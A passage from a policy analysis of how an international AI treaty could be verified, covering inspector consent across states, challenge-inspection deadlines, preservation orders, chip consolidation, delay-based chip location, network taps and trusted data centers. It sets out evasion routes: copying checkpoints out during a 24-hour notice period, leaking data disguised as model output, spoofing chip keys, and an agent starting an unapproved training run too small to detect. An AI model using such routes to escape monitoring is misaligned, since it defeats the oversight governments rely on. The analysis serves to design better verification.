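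On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. According to the American account, the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and its staff would see complete working papers and could interview anyone involved. The Chinese regulator said the papers would pass through Chinese authorities and Chinese officials would take part in interviews. Both accounts can be true, and the agreement's ambiguity may have helped each side to sign.

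More than 30 PCAOB inspectors then worked in Hong Kong from September to November. They examined eight audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese practice and PwC's Hong Kong practice. In December 2022 the PCAOB reported that it had received complete access and withdrew its finding, which removed the immediate threat of delisting. Later that month Congress shortened the period from three years to two, so a new refusal could lead to delisting sooner. In May 2023 the PCAOB published its inspection reports, which listed serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

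The Chinese authorities allowed the papers to be brought to Hong Kong, a location both sides accepted, so the inspectors could examine them without visiting the companies or the mainland. An AI agreement could offer a reluctant host state the same option for records, but not for chips.

Pressure also had a drawback. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, citing the expense of keeping their listings. Whatever their reasons, some of the companies whose papers China would most want to protect would no longer face inspections. A state that feared AI inspections could similarly move its most sensitive projects off any hardware that a foreign government can threaten to cut off.

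### Goods that Americans had to see for themselves

The other case concerned the visits US Commerce Department officials make to check that buyers of sensitive American exports have the goods and use them as promised. In China, these end-use checks rely on a 2004 understanding under which China's Ministry of Commerce arranges each visit and accompanies the officials, so China consents to visits one at a time. The visits stopped during the pandemic, and the Commerce Department complained that China had prevented checks for more than two years.

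Under a timetable the department set on 7 October 2022, it would begin putting a company on its Unverified List if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days after the request. Suppliers to a listed company lose the exemptions that let them ship some goods without a licence. After 60 more days without a check, the company could go on the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send most American goods to companies on that list, and applications are often refused. The department put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List the day it set the timetable.

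China began to host visits again. By December 2022 the department had removed 25 Chinese organisations from the list after satisfactory checks, and in August 2023 it removed 27 more. Russia, at war in Ukraine and under wide American sanctions, allowed no checks, and the department moved nine Russian organisations to the harsher list. In December 2023 the department added to the original list 13 Chinese companies that it had been unable to verify.

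In both cases the penalty fell on companies but their government made the decision, so the companies had a strong reason to lobby it. This pressure worked on China, which wanted the trade, but not on Russia, which had already lost most of it. Neither case shows that a state would open a project it considers vital to its security, because audit papers and machine tools are much less sensitive than the training code of a country's best AI model.

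The deadlines would also need to be far shorter for AI. The developer's 4,000 chips would take just under three days to complete a training run of the size that MIRI's draft agreement bans, so they could finish about 40 such runs in the 120 days between a request and addition to the Entity List. An agreement could require State C to suspend the account at once and argue about the visit afterwards.

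### Data centers under another country's law

Some governments have agreed to treat part of a data center as if it belonged to another country. Inspectors who have only the host state's permission may still be refused entry there.

Estonia keeps most of its public records only in digital form and worries about losing them in an invasion or a cyberattack. On 20 June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to store copies of its most important databases in a government data center there. Estonia controls the servers, and Luxembourg's officials may not search the rooms that hold them or enter without Estonia's permission. People call the site a data embassy because its protections are similar to those of an embassy, although it has no diplomats. Monaco followed Estonia's example and made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

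By contrast, a 2018 Bahraini law meant to attract cloud companies puts data that foreign customers keep in Bahraini data centers under the law of the customer's own country, without giving the premises any special status. That country's courts can issue orders about the data, and Bahrain will help to enforce them.

Saudi Arabia combined the two ideas in a draft Global AI Hub Law, published for comment in April 2025. The draft has three types of hub. A foreign government could run a private hub for its own use, with privileges like those of an embassy. In an extended hub, a company would operate the data center under the law of a foreign state that had made an agreement with Saudi Arabia. In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would serve foreign customers whose data fell under the law of a chosen foreign state, and Saudi authorities would help enforce that state's court orders.

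Inspecting a data embassy or a private hub would require the guest state's consent as well as the host's. If inspectors wanted to see chips in such a hub in State C, State C could let them into the country and up to the building, but the guest state would have to let them inside. The site is still State C's territory, as it is with an ordinary embassy. State C could cut off the electricity or end the agreement, but it has promised not to enter.

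This would be a serious problem if the guest had not joined the AI agreement. A non-member could put 10,000 chips in a private hub inside a member state, and the host could truthfully tell inspectors that it had no right to admit them. The chemical rule for places under a non-member's control would only require the host to try to get them access. An AI agreement would do better to forbid members from granting this status to any building whose AI chips exceed the size limit, unless the guest state has accepted inspections. This ban would not affect Estonia's copies of its land register.

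Bahrain's approach could help inspectors. If State D, which has not joined the agreement, had a law like Bahrain's, the developer's checkpoints there would come under State A's law, and a court in State A could order the storage operator to preserve them or hand them over. State D would have agreed to this for commercial reasons, without taking a position on AI. The order would cover only the data, so anyone inspecting the drives in person would still need State D's permission. State D could also repeal the law.

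### A company, an employee and chips in three states

The worked case is difficult mostly because it has several host states at once. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues and the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It site have the same clause on research split across countries. It requires each state to stop the part it funds, hosts or supervises, even when a company, its employee and its chips are in three different countries.

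Suppose the developer in State A hires an engineer in State E, also a member, to run a banned experiment on the chips in State C. State A must stop the company from paying for it, State E must stop the engineer from running it, and State C must stop the data center from hosting it. None can excuse itself by saying that the violation happened elsewhere. Any one of the three governments can end the experiment by doing its job.

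The clause is harder to apply to agents than to engineers. The state where an engineer lives can arrest her, but an agent has no nationality or home, and its model may run on chips in one country while its program runs on ordinary servers in another. The draft does not address agents directly, but its ban on hosting and supervising probably applies to the states where the model and program run and to the state whose company assigned the task. An agreement on automated research should say this explicitly, because a developer could otherwise argue that nobody in any member state had conducted the research.

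Responsibility also doesn't give inspectors access. In this example, the evidence would include an employment contract in A, a laptop in E and job logs in C, and each state's police can collect only what is on their own territory. The MIRI draft requires the state where a suspected site is located to grant access to it, so inspectors would need permission from all three states. Each state must also approve the inspection team, so each could object to individual inspectors. The draft has its technical body keep lists of approved inspectors ready, which would prevent some of the delay.

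The table applies the treaty rules to the invented developer, with each state answering for what it controls.

| Place | Whose consent inspectors need | Who should accompany them | Who should answer if they leave without the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's offices, State A | State A, in advance by treaty | Officials of State A | State A |
| Provider's headquarters, State B | State B, in advance by treaty | Officials of State B | State B |
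| Data hall, State C | State C, in advance by treaty | Officials of State C, the provider's staff and someone sent by State A | State C for entry, State B for the provider's records, State A for the developer's keys |
| Checkpoint storage, State D | State D, which has promised nothing | Whoever State D chooses | State A, for letting its developer keep copies there |

Sending someone from State A to the data hall in State C follows the conventional forces treaty. If the escort included an engineer from the developer, that person could log in on the spot, explain what a job was for and unlock the files the inspectors had come to see. Splitting responsibility this way would also let the inspectors know which government to press. If they reached the racks but found every file encrypted, State A would be the government that had broken its promise.

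Starting from the chemical convention's rule, State A would have to ask State D to admit inspectors, and State D could agree to one visit without joining any treaty. A stricter rule would be easier to enforce: State A could forbid its developers to keep checkpoints in any country that has not agreed in advance to inspections. Because storage is easy to move, a developer would lose little by keeping its spare copies in another country. The developer could delete the copies already in State D, but inspectors could not rule out that someone there had kept another.

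### Taiwan

Consent is also awkward where governments disagree about whether the host is a state. Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, so an agreement that left it out would not cover the industry's most important factories. China regards Taiwan as its own territory and would object to Taiwan joining as a state, and the MIRI draft would give China a veto over the agreement's main decisions.

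Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan is not treated as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement with Taiwan and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI and accept both routine and challenge inspections.

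Taiwan's nuclear inspections make this approach more promising than it may sound. Taiwan signed and ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty around 1970, when its government still held China's seat at the United Nations. Beijing has held that seat since 1971 and now sits on the IAEA's board, yet the inspections in Taiwan have continued. Inspectors have access to the facilities even though it remains unsettled whose consent they rely on.

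The AI version would be harder in one respect, because Taiwan built its reactors to supply its own electricity, but its chip factories supply most of the world. Chinese officials would probably want a say over inspections of the factories, and Taiwan would fear that inspectors nominated by China would learn how the factories work. It would help to limit the team to nationals Taiwan accepts and to have inspectors count only finished chips, without examining the manufacturing process.

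The same approach could work for a state like D that stays out of the treaty for political reasons. Such a state could make an agreement with the inspectorate about one storage site or one cloud region without accepting the rest of it.

### States that refuse altogether

Some governments may not want any arrangement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement can still work if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A holdout that cannot buy the chips would need an impractically long time to train a frontier model, and the chips it already has would wear out and become obsolete. It could not simply rent chips instead, because inspectors would check how the members' data centers were used.

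The team would also give states reasons to join. Poorer countries could get technical help, some funding for monitoring, and access to the members' computing for permitted uses. States that stayed out could face bans on the sale of their AI services, sanctions and, in an extreme case, sabotage of a forbidden project.

The team acknowledges that holdouts cause problems. Monitoring them costs money, which discourages small countries from joining early. Members could secretly move research there, and a few leading researchers who emigrated could greatly improve a weak program. Research in a holdout could shrink the cluster that a dangerous project needs, although the team thinks a state with few chips would need many years to cancel out the members' advantage.

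Like the threat to withhold export licences, this works poorly against a state that already has a large stock of chips, and the team calls it vital that such states join. Its historical examples are also mixed. It cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with states that seek dangerous technology, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their notes on withdrawal. That record may be tolerable for nuclear weapons, but MIRI argues for its agreement on the grounds that even one superintelligence, built anywhere, would be too many.

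State D is easier to deal with than these holdouts because it only stores files. Chip controls cannot remove a checkpoint from a hard drive, but they can make it hard to use. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each fills the memory of at least 25 H100s, more than the 16 that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. Anyone running it in a member state would therefore need a declared cluster, and anyone running it in State D would need to have smuggled in at least 25 chips.

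The margin is thin, though, because engineers often compress a finished model to one byte per parameter with little loss of quality, and it would then fit on 13 H100s. That is few enough to hide in an office in State D, or to own legally in a member state without declaring them. Thirteen chips could run some agents but are far too few for a frontier training run. A few copies in State D are therefore a minor problem for a rule about training but a real gap in a rule about agents. Only State D's consent or the developer's own restraint would close that gap.

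### The sovereignty objection

Host governments may object that they would be giving up control of their own territory. They would admit foreign officials, who might be spies, to buildings their laws protect. They would also have little say in the rules. The MIRI draft begins with a council of only the United States and China, which approves every challenge inspection and can change the agreement. A country such as Malaysia or Norway would host inspections without voting on them.

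One reply is that a state exercises its sovereignty when it makes a treaty. The Permanent Court of International Justice took this view in 1923, after Germany refused to let the steamer *Wimbledon* carry munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal. Germany had promised in the Treaty of Versailles to keep the canal open, and the court held that the promise bound it. But Germany had signed that treaty after losing a war, so the case does little to reassure a small state that suspects it has no real choice.

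The older treaties offer a more practical answer, because hosts kept real powers. They could escort inspectors, check their equipment and remove those who misbehaved, and there were limits on what inspectors could do on site. The MIRI draft also allows foreigners less physical access to sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring instead. Scher and colleagues note that other members may find this unfair, and they are probably right, since the states with the most sensitive sites would be the powerful ones. Giving large host states a vote on the council would address more of the host states' complaint than any rule about escorts.

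MIRI argues that a superintelligence built in one country would threaten every other, so no state can call it a domestic matter. This argument persuades only governments that already believe in the danger. Others will see inspections as a burden that larger countries want to impose on them, and will ask for chips, money or market access in return for consent.

How the members obtain consent also affects whether it is valid. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it, and a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter. The MIRI draft allows members to take "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, that is about to develop superintelligence. These include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. The draft justifies them as self-defence, but many international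 lawyers deny that self-defence covers a threat that is still developing.

If State D agreed to inspections because it feared an air strike, a later government could argue that the agreement had never been valid. Economic pressure does not clearly invalidate consent. China let the auditors in to keep its companies listed on American exchanges, and nobody has seriously argued that its consent was void.

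## Covering many places at once, or reducing their number

Even if States A, B and C have all agreed to admit inspectors, evidence can disappear from one of the project's locations while inspectors are at another. An agreement could have inspectors visit every location at the same time, confine the restricted work to a few declared locations, or rely mostly on monitoring equipment and send people only to check that the equipment is intact.

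### A day's notice and a three-minute copy

MIRI's draft agreement gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors for a challenge inspection. The treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book sets the same deadline, counted from when the international agency calls for a visit.

The trillion-parameter checkpoint described earlier is two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that links of 100 gigabits a second are typical at the edge of a data center. Such a link could send the checkpoint in 160 seconds. Real transfers are slower because drive speeds limit them and other traffic shares the line, but even at a tenth of the speed the copy takes less than half an hour. The 24-hour notice period is 540 times as long as the 160-second copy. A developer would run out of time only if its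 connection were slower than about 185 megabits a second, and many homes have faster ones.

During the waiting period, both texts allow officials to watch the site and search any people or vehicles that leave it. That should work for chips, since the developer's 4,000 would fill about 500 servers weighing over 100 kilograms each, and nobody could remove them without trucks. But neither text's article on inspections mentions data leaving through a cable. After 24 hours, inspectors could be fairly confident that the chips were still there but would know very little about the files.

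The actual warning may be longer than a day, because MIRI's draft lets a state that suspects another first ask it for an explanation. The other state has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. The developer's 4,000 chips could finish a training run of the banned size in three days. Scher and colleagues adapted the request for an explanation from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and say that five may also be too long.

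The inspected state may also hear about the visit before the 24 hours begin. Because the United States and China must both agree to each inspection under MIRI's draft, either could veto one on its own territory, or quietly warn the company and let it go ahead. The book's treaty requires only a majority of its council, so a single member can't block an inspection if the council has at least three members, but any member could still give advance warning.

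### Freezing the records before anyone travels

Inspectors can avoid this race by preserving the evidence first and visiting later. In the worked case, it could go like this:

1. The inspectorate sends a preservation order to the provider's headquarters in State B. The order names the developer's account but gives no reasons.
2. The provider starts keeping every version of every file in the account, in all regions, along with the logs and billing records. It also stops anyone from destroying encryption keys that it manages.
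3. Officials in State A serve the same order on the developer, whose own equipment may hold other keys and records.
4. Inspectors enter the offices in State A and the data hall in State C.

The provider should go first because it can preserve files without the developer noticing. Blocking all deletions would alert the developer, because several hundred agents that constantly clear out temporary files would start reporting errors within seconds. The provider could instead let deletions appear to work while keeping the deleted files, as cloud storage services can already do.

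The two orders still need to arrive close together, because a developer that holds its own keys could destroy them. A 100-gigabit link could also carry 22 copies of the checkpoint in an hour. Covering a developer like Anthropic, which has at least five large suppliers, would take at least five orders to providers at nearly the same time.

A stronger measure is to freeze the account so that no jobs run, which would stop a forbidden training run while the governments argue about access. But a freeze is expensive if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. At the earlier price of $2.50 per chip-hour, 4,000 idle chips waste $240,000 a day in rent, not counting the researchers' lost time. Preserving files costs little more than the storage. An agreement could therefore allow preservation orders on fairly weak evidence and require much better evidence for a freeze, with compensation for mistakes.

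Competition inspectors have learned not to let the inspected company control the freeze. In 2009 European Commission officials inspected the Czech energy group EPH and told it to block several email accounts. Someone reset one password so the account's owner could get back in, and staff diverted messages meant for other accounts to a server. The Commission fined the group €2.5 million in 2012. A cloud provider has less reason than the customer to cheat, but it may not want to lose the customer.

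Once providers have preserved the records, inspectors don't have to enter every place at once. One team could visit State A on Monday and State C on Thursday. Simultaneous entry is still worthwhile for evidence that no provider can preserve, such as drives in an office cupboard, servers the developer owns, or testimony from staff who might agree on a story. Preservation by providers also misses any cloud account that inspectors don't know about.

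### How quickly twenty inspections run out

Both texts limit challenge inspections to 20 a year on any one member's territory. MIRI's draft does not define a site for the purpose of this limit. If each cloud region counts as a separate site, inspecting a project that uses four regions in one country would take four of the 20 inspections. Inspecting five such projects once each would use up the year's limit.

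Cloud regions usually contain several data centers, so counting each building separately would use up the allowance even faster. A project in four regions of three buildings each would take 12 inspections, leaving eight, too few for a second project of the same size. A developer could exhaust the allowance unintentionally by renting chips wherever they were available.

The same limit would also apply to countries with very different amounts of computing capacity. By the rough estimate cited earlier, the United States has over half of the world's capacity, but it would face no more challenge inspections than a country with one data center. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe tied each state's quota to the number of military units it had, and an AI agreement could tie quotas to the number of registered chips.

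The limit of 20 challenge inspections does not apply to routine visits. MIRI's draft gives inspectors regular access to declared facilities, so they could visit the data hall in State C as often as they needed. Challenge inspections are for other places, including storage sites without AI chips, unregistered clusters, and perhaps offices and the provider's control plane. Spreading a project over more regions tends to add such places.

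One remedy would be to count inspections by project instead of by place, so that inspecting the developer's project would use up one inspection in each country, however many buildings it involved. Governments would worry that this allowed an endless search. To prevent that, the agreement could limit the visit to places that appear in the preserved records and cap the total number of days.

In MIRI's draft, the American and Chinese governments would run their own verification programs alongside the technical body, which would have to share everything it learns with them. Their intelligence agencies could find suspicious places without using up an inspection. This would help the other members much less, because they would have to rely on what those two governments choose to tell them.

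### Bringing the chips to declared places

An agreement could instead reduce the number of places to inspect. Besides the register of covered chip clusters described earlier, Article V of MIRI's draft requires each state to gather those clusters into declared facilities. States have 120 days to do both, and must then update the register at least every 90 days.

A state must give the technical body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips, at home or abroad, and wait for its approval. Inspectors may watch the move, and the technical body can require a record of everyone who handled the chips. Broken chips count as working ones until officials certify their destruction.

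The facilities must also be few enough and accessible enough to inspect. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to any covered cluster within 12 hours. That would leave about 12 hours for the flight if the team is to arrive within the 24-hour notice period. If a state has too many sites, the technical body can make it merge some.

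Most chips could stay where they are, in large, privately owned data centers with cameras and other security added. States would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s into larger buildings, and the owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft's appendix on finding chips sets target dates by cluster size. The table compares these dates with the time a cluster of each size would need to finish a banned training run.

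| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time to finish a banned run | Target date for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For every cluster size except the largest, the target date falls at about the time a cluster could first complete a banned run, so the schedule looks well chosen. The largest data centers could finish several runs on the first day, but governments probably already know where these are.

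The last row conflicts with Article V. By the appendix's estimate, the search for the smallest covered clusters will take until the second year, but the article requires all of them to be in declared facilities after 120 days, so a government that searched honestly could still be in breach on day 121. It would be better for an agreement to include the appendix's dates in the article.

Fewer sites would also make it possible to station inspectors permanently. Under the INF Treaty, 30 American inspectors lived next to a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement lasted 13 years, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 Alva Myrdal Centre study of arms control inspections by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. Resident inspectors don't have to announce a visit,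 so the site's operators don't get a day to prepare.

The OPCW has about 100 inspectors for the whole world. With resident teams of 30, a staff that size could cover three data centers, so such teams would be practical only at a handful of the largest sites unless they were much smaller.

### What consolidation costs

The direct cost is hard to estimate because someone has to build space for the relocated chips. At the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, a 1,000-chip cluster is worth about $31 million, not counting any building work. They suggest that governments could buy chips outright or offer owners cheap electricity. In the United States, the government would probably have to pay compensation for anything it seized, because the Fifth Amendment requires it to do so when it takes private property for public use.

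Daily operations would also suffer. Cankaya and colleagues cite figures from Meta's training of Llama 3 that imply one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use. On the developer's 4,000 chips, that is about two failures a day. Not every failure means replacing a chip, but a provider that had to give 14 days' notice for each replacement would need to keep spares in the building, and inspectors would have to count those too. The draft exempts emergency transfers made for safety or security reasons, which may not include ordinary breakdowns.

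The most serious objection concerns security. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in concentrating chips, because they are easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. A host state might refuse for the same reason, since a declared list of its most valuable computers would help anyone planning an attack. Drones have already struck Amazon's facilities in the Middle East. Inspectors could keep the list secret, and satellites can already find the largest sites, so declaring sites mainly adds risk for the smaller ones.

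Consolidation could also give governments too much control over who gets to use computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse centralised infrastructure, but reply that an unrestricted race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more, in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That reply works only for readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Limiting the rule to large clusters and giving several states a say in any shutdown would probably reassure other readers more.

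Some developers of decentralised systems want to spread computing out. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes a network in which strangers rent out spare time on their machines, such as a student's graphics card, a design studio's workstation at night or a school computer lab. The network is supposed to make cheating unprofitable by auditing machines at random and holding back earnings until the checks are complete. It would run trained models, which is most of what research agents need. Under MIRI's definition, the network could count as a covered cluster if its machines worked together, and its members would then have to move their chips to a declared facility. Few students would know that, and nobody would be responsible for telling them. Because the network is only a proposal, there is little reason yet to expect it to draw much research away from data centers, but rules based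 on location would be poorly suited to controlling it.

Moving the chips would also leave the project's files where they are. The draft requires 14 days' notice for moving a chip but none for copying a checkpoint. In the worked case, the hall in State C would be declared, but the copies in State D would not. An agreement could add a short rule allowing covered projects to store checkpoints, code and logs only in declared facilities in member states. The developer would then have to keep its fire backup in, say, State A instead of State D, a small inconvenience compared with moving chips. The rule would remove State D from the case, except for copies already made there.

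### Proving where a chip is

Remote checks could replace some of the remaining visits. The simplest tests whether a chip is where its owner declared it to be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds must be within 400 kilometers of the server. A chip 3,000 kilometers away needs at least 30 milliseconds. The owner can delay the answer but can't speed it up, so a distant chip can't appear closer than it is.

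The main weakness of this method is that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could install it in another device near the server and send the chip itself elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded in 2024 that chips probably needed better security before governments could rely on their answers.

A newer assessment, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), is more optimistic. It rates checks based on delay as highly effective and estimates that export officials, who don't yet use them, could introduce them within about a year. The two judgments differ less than they seem to, because they concern different adversaries. Export officials mostly face smugglers and benefit from any check that makes smuggling more expensive, while a treaty has to withstand governments that can spend a great deal on opening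 one chip.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining several methods. Delay measurements would run constantly, occasional video inspections would confirm them, and people would visit when the shipment was high-risk or something looked wrong. They note that someone could fake a video tour, for instance with AI-generated footage, and that delay measurements reveal little while chips are in a warehouse or on a ship. They also suggest asking an owner, at short notice, to send back a few randomly chosen chips, which the owner would find hard to do if the chips were somewhere else.

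For rented machines, location is the easier part to verify. The method would confirm that the 4,000 chips were still in State C, but not which customer was using them. It would also provide no information about checkpoints, which can't respond to its queries.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a related check on chip use. Auditors would send puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn that the chip was occupied but not what it was computing. They would also receive regular usage reports, and visits would be used to check these reports against the machines and look for tampering.

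### Records that an owner cannot rewrite

Inspectors could learn what the machines are doing without reading everything by using the cable devices described earlier, called network taps. The inspectors would keep only fingerprints, or hashes, of the data crossing the cables, and later ask the owner for the data behind a few hashes chosen at random. An agreement could treat a refusal, or a claim to have lost the data, as a violation.

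Inspectors need to check only a small number of records, and that number doesn't depend on how many records there are in total. If the owner has lied about a fraction *p* of its records and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one lie is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching an owner that lied about one record in a thousand.

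How often inspectors check does matter. Suppose the developer secretly sends one two-terabyte checkpoint out of State C. A 100-gigabit link running at full speed carries 1,080 terabytes a day, so the checkpoint is about 0.19% of that day's traffic. If inspectors draw 3,200 equal-sized samples from that day, they have about a 99.7% chance of hitting the checkpoint. If they spread the same 3,200 samples over a whole year, the chance falls to 1.6%. Software would have to do this sampling every day, since people could not keep up.

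Cankaya and colleagues' version needs no processor that both sides trust. Each side watches the same signal through an optical splitter, a passive glass device that sends part of the light down a second fiber, so each can confirm that the other receives only what they agreed. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the equipment could monitor clusters of more than 100,000 chips, and that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

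But the device exists only as a design and, according to the paper, still needs testing. Some information could also leave disguised as ordinary model output, which the paper treats as the main remaining problem. The scheme assumes that the taps cover every route by which data can leave the building, and only people or sensors on site can confirm that.

### The jointly trusted data center

The developer doesn't want inspectors to see its code, and the inspectors don't want to rely on the developer's own computer to check the record they picked. One answer is to build a data center that both sides trust.

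*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford University's AI governance initiative, proposes combining such a center with special-purpose monitoring hardware in ordinary data centers. The hardware supplies the evidence, and the joint center runs the checks without exposing the secrets. The developer might send the center the code and data for one randomly chosen job. The center would rerun part of the job, compare the result with the recorded hash, apply the agreement's rule, and report only whether the job passed.

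For the unapproved run in the worked case, this would show how large the run was and what kind of model it produced. The rule on human approval is harder to test, because the center could check that the records included an authorised person's signature but not whether that person had read what they signed.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their conclusion is more credible because they deliberately make difficult assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. That assumption also means their scheme would need monitoring equipment in small data centers as well as large ones. Remote checking would make each site easier to cover but would not reduce the number of sites.

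The joint center does not exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the mutually trusted computers it would need "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the infrastructure still to be built. Each side would want to inspect the building from the foundations up, choose some of the hardware, and monitor the entrances. Like any other site, the center would also need the consent of a host state.

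*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted online for criticism, proposes running the checks inside each monitored facility, on computers with no outside connection, instead of in a separate building. Confidential data would never leave the facility, which removes the risk of sending secrets to another country, but every monitored facility would need its own set of trusted machines. A country with three large data centers might prefer that, but one with 300 small ones probably would not.

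### What people would still have to visit

Most remote methods need someone to install the equipment, and all of them depend on nobody interfering with it.

| Method | Where it stands in 2026 | What still needs a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Signal delay to locate chips | Not in use for export checks; possible within about a year | Chips in storage or transit, and chips that stop answering |
| Video inspection | Fairly well established | The cameras, at installation and whenever the footage looks odd |
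| Network taps with hashed records | A design, with no hardware demonstration | The cables, the taps and the perimeter of the building |
| Jointly trusted data center | Not built | The center itself, during construction and afterwards |

The working draft gives the most specific list of what people would do. Guards or sensors would continuously monitor the cables that connect the taps, the outside of the building, any radio or sound signals from the servers, and who entered the data center and which devices they touched. Inspectors would occasionally check a random selection of other items, including seals, sensors and who had made each device. The draft treats chips made by the other side as untrustworthy even after an inspection, because inspectors can't see what a chip designer hid inside.

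The system is meant to reduce visits, but it requires a lot of physical work, all of it at the data center. Inspectors would still have to visit State C. With the taps in place, they would check a few cables and boxes there instead of interpreting thousands of racks, and they could do this without AI expertise.

This would help with recruitment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A treaty body paying its usual salaries could hire people to check seals, but probably not people who can read a developer's training code.

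Inspectors also have to expect deception. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The group allegedly replaced servers it had already shipped with non-working copies and attached manufacturer's labels and serial numbers to them. Counting racks would not have exposed the copies. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone they meet, look for altered labels and make sure that machines actually run.

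The equipment will raise false alarms too. A hash may fail to match because the owner cheated or because a memory chip had a fault, and the mismatch looks the same in both cases. According to the working draft, states need an agreed series of steps for finding the cause, with more disclosure at each step. Without one, a cheat could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or an honest error could wreck the agreement.

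### Ninety-nine inspection mechanisms

Arms control treaties have combined visits and remote monitoring in many ways. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the Alva Myrdal Centre's database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, dating from 1959 to 2015, to see which kinds of treaty use which kinds of inspector.

In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other under 95% of the mechanisms, and international organisations supplied the inspectors under 4.9%. In treaties among several states, international organisations supplied them under 47.4%. These percentages would fit 3 of 61 mechanisms and 18 of 38, so the counts are small, but the difference is large. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that hundreds of mutual inspections are difficult to organise and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

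They also found that international organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. The IAEA leaves cameras and seals in nuclear plants, and the organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty has a worldwide network of 337 monitoring facilities. This suggests that permanent bodies find it worthwhile to install equipment. The analysis counted types of mechanism and did not measure how well they worked, so it does not show that equipment catches more cheating.

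A third finding is less certain. All ten clauses in the data that forbid interfering with another state's satellites and other monitoring technology, and all seven that forbid concealment, came from treaties between two states. But Scher and colleagues point to similar language in the 1996 test ban treaty, which is multilateral, and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe also has such clauses. The result may depend on how the researchers classified the texts. MIRI's draft includes both prohibitions.

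Based on these findings, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspection body with two main layers. The first would be a global monitoring network that collects data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with information that companies volunteer. The second would be on-site inspections, which could be routine, requested by a state or prompted by unusual data. The proposal came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and the group says it still needs to work out the details, including how sensitive the network should be.

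### Inspections that start without an accusation

The most distinctive part of the proposal is an automatic right of challenge, under which a large enough anomaly in the data on computing power use would trigger an inspection without any government having to ask. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states rarely request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. No state is known to have used the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection procedure, which supports their argument. MIRI's draft has a similar weakness, because the United States or China could protect an ally by withholding consent.

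Automatic triggers would produce many false alarms. If a system checked 1,000 data centers every day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would raise 365 false alarms a year. Sending a team each time would be expensive, and governments would soon stop cooperating. A trigger would be easier to accept if it first produced a preservation order, which costs little and embarrasses nobody if kept confidential. The operator would then have a short time to explain, and inspectors would travel only if the explanation was inadequate.

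Electricity and export data would also reveal only large violations. If an agent started an unapproved run on 64 of the developer's chips, 0.3% of the 20,000 in the building, the change in power draw would be indistinguishable from the other tenants' activity. A network of this kind might detect a secret data center but would miss an agent that broke the approval rule.

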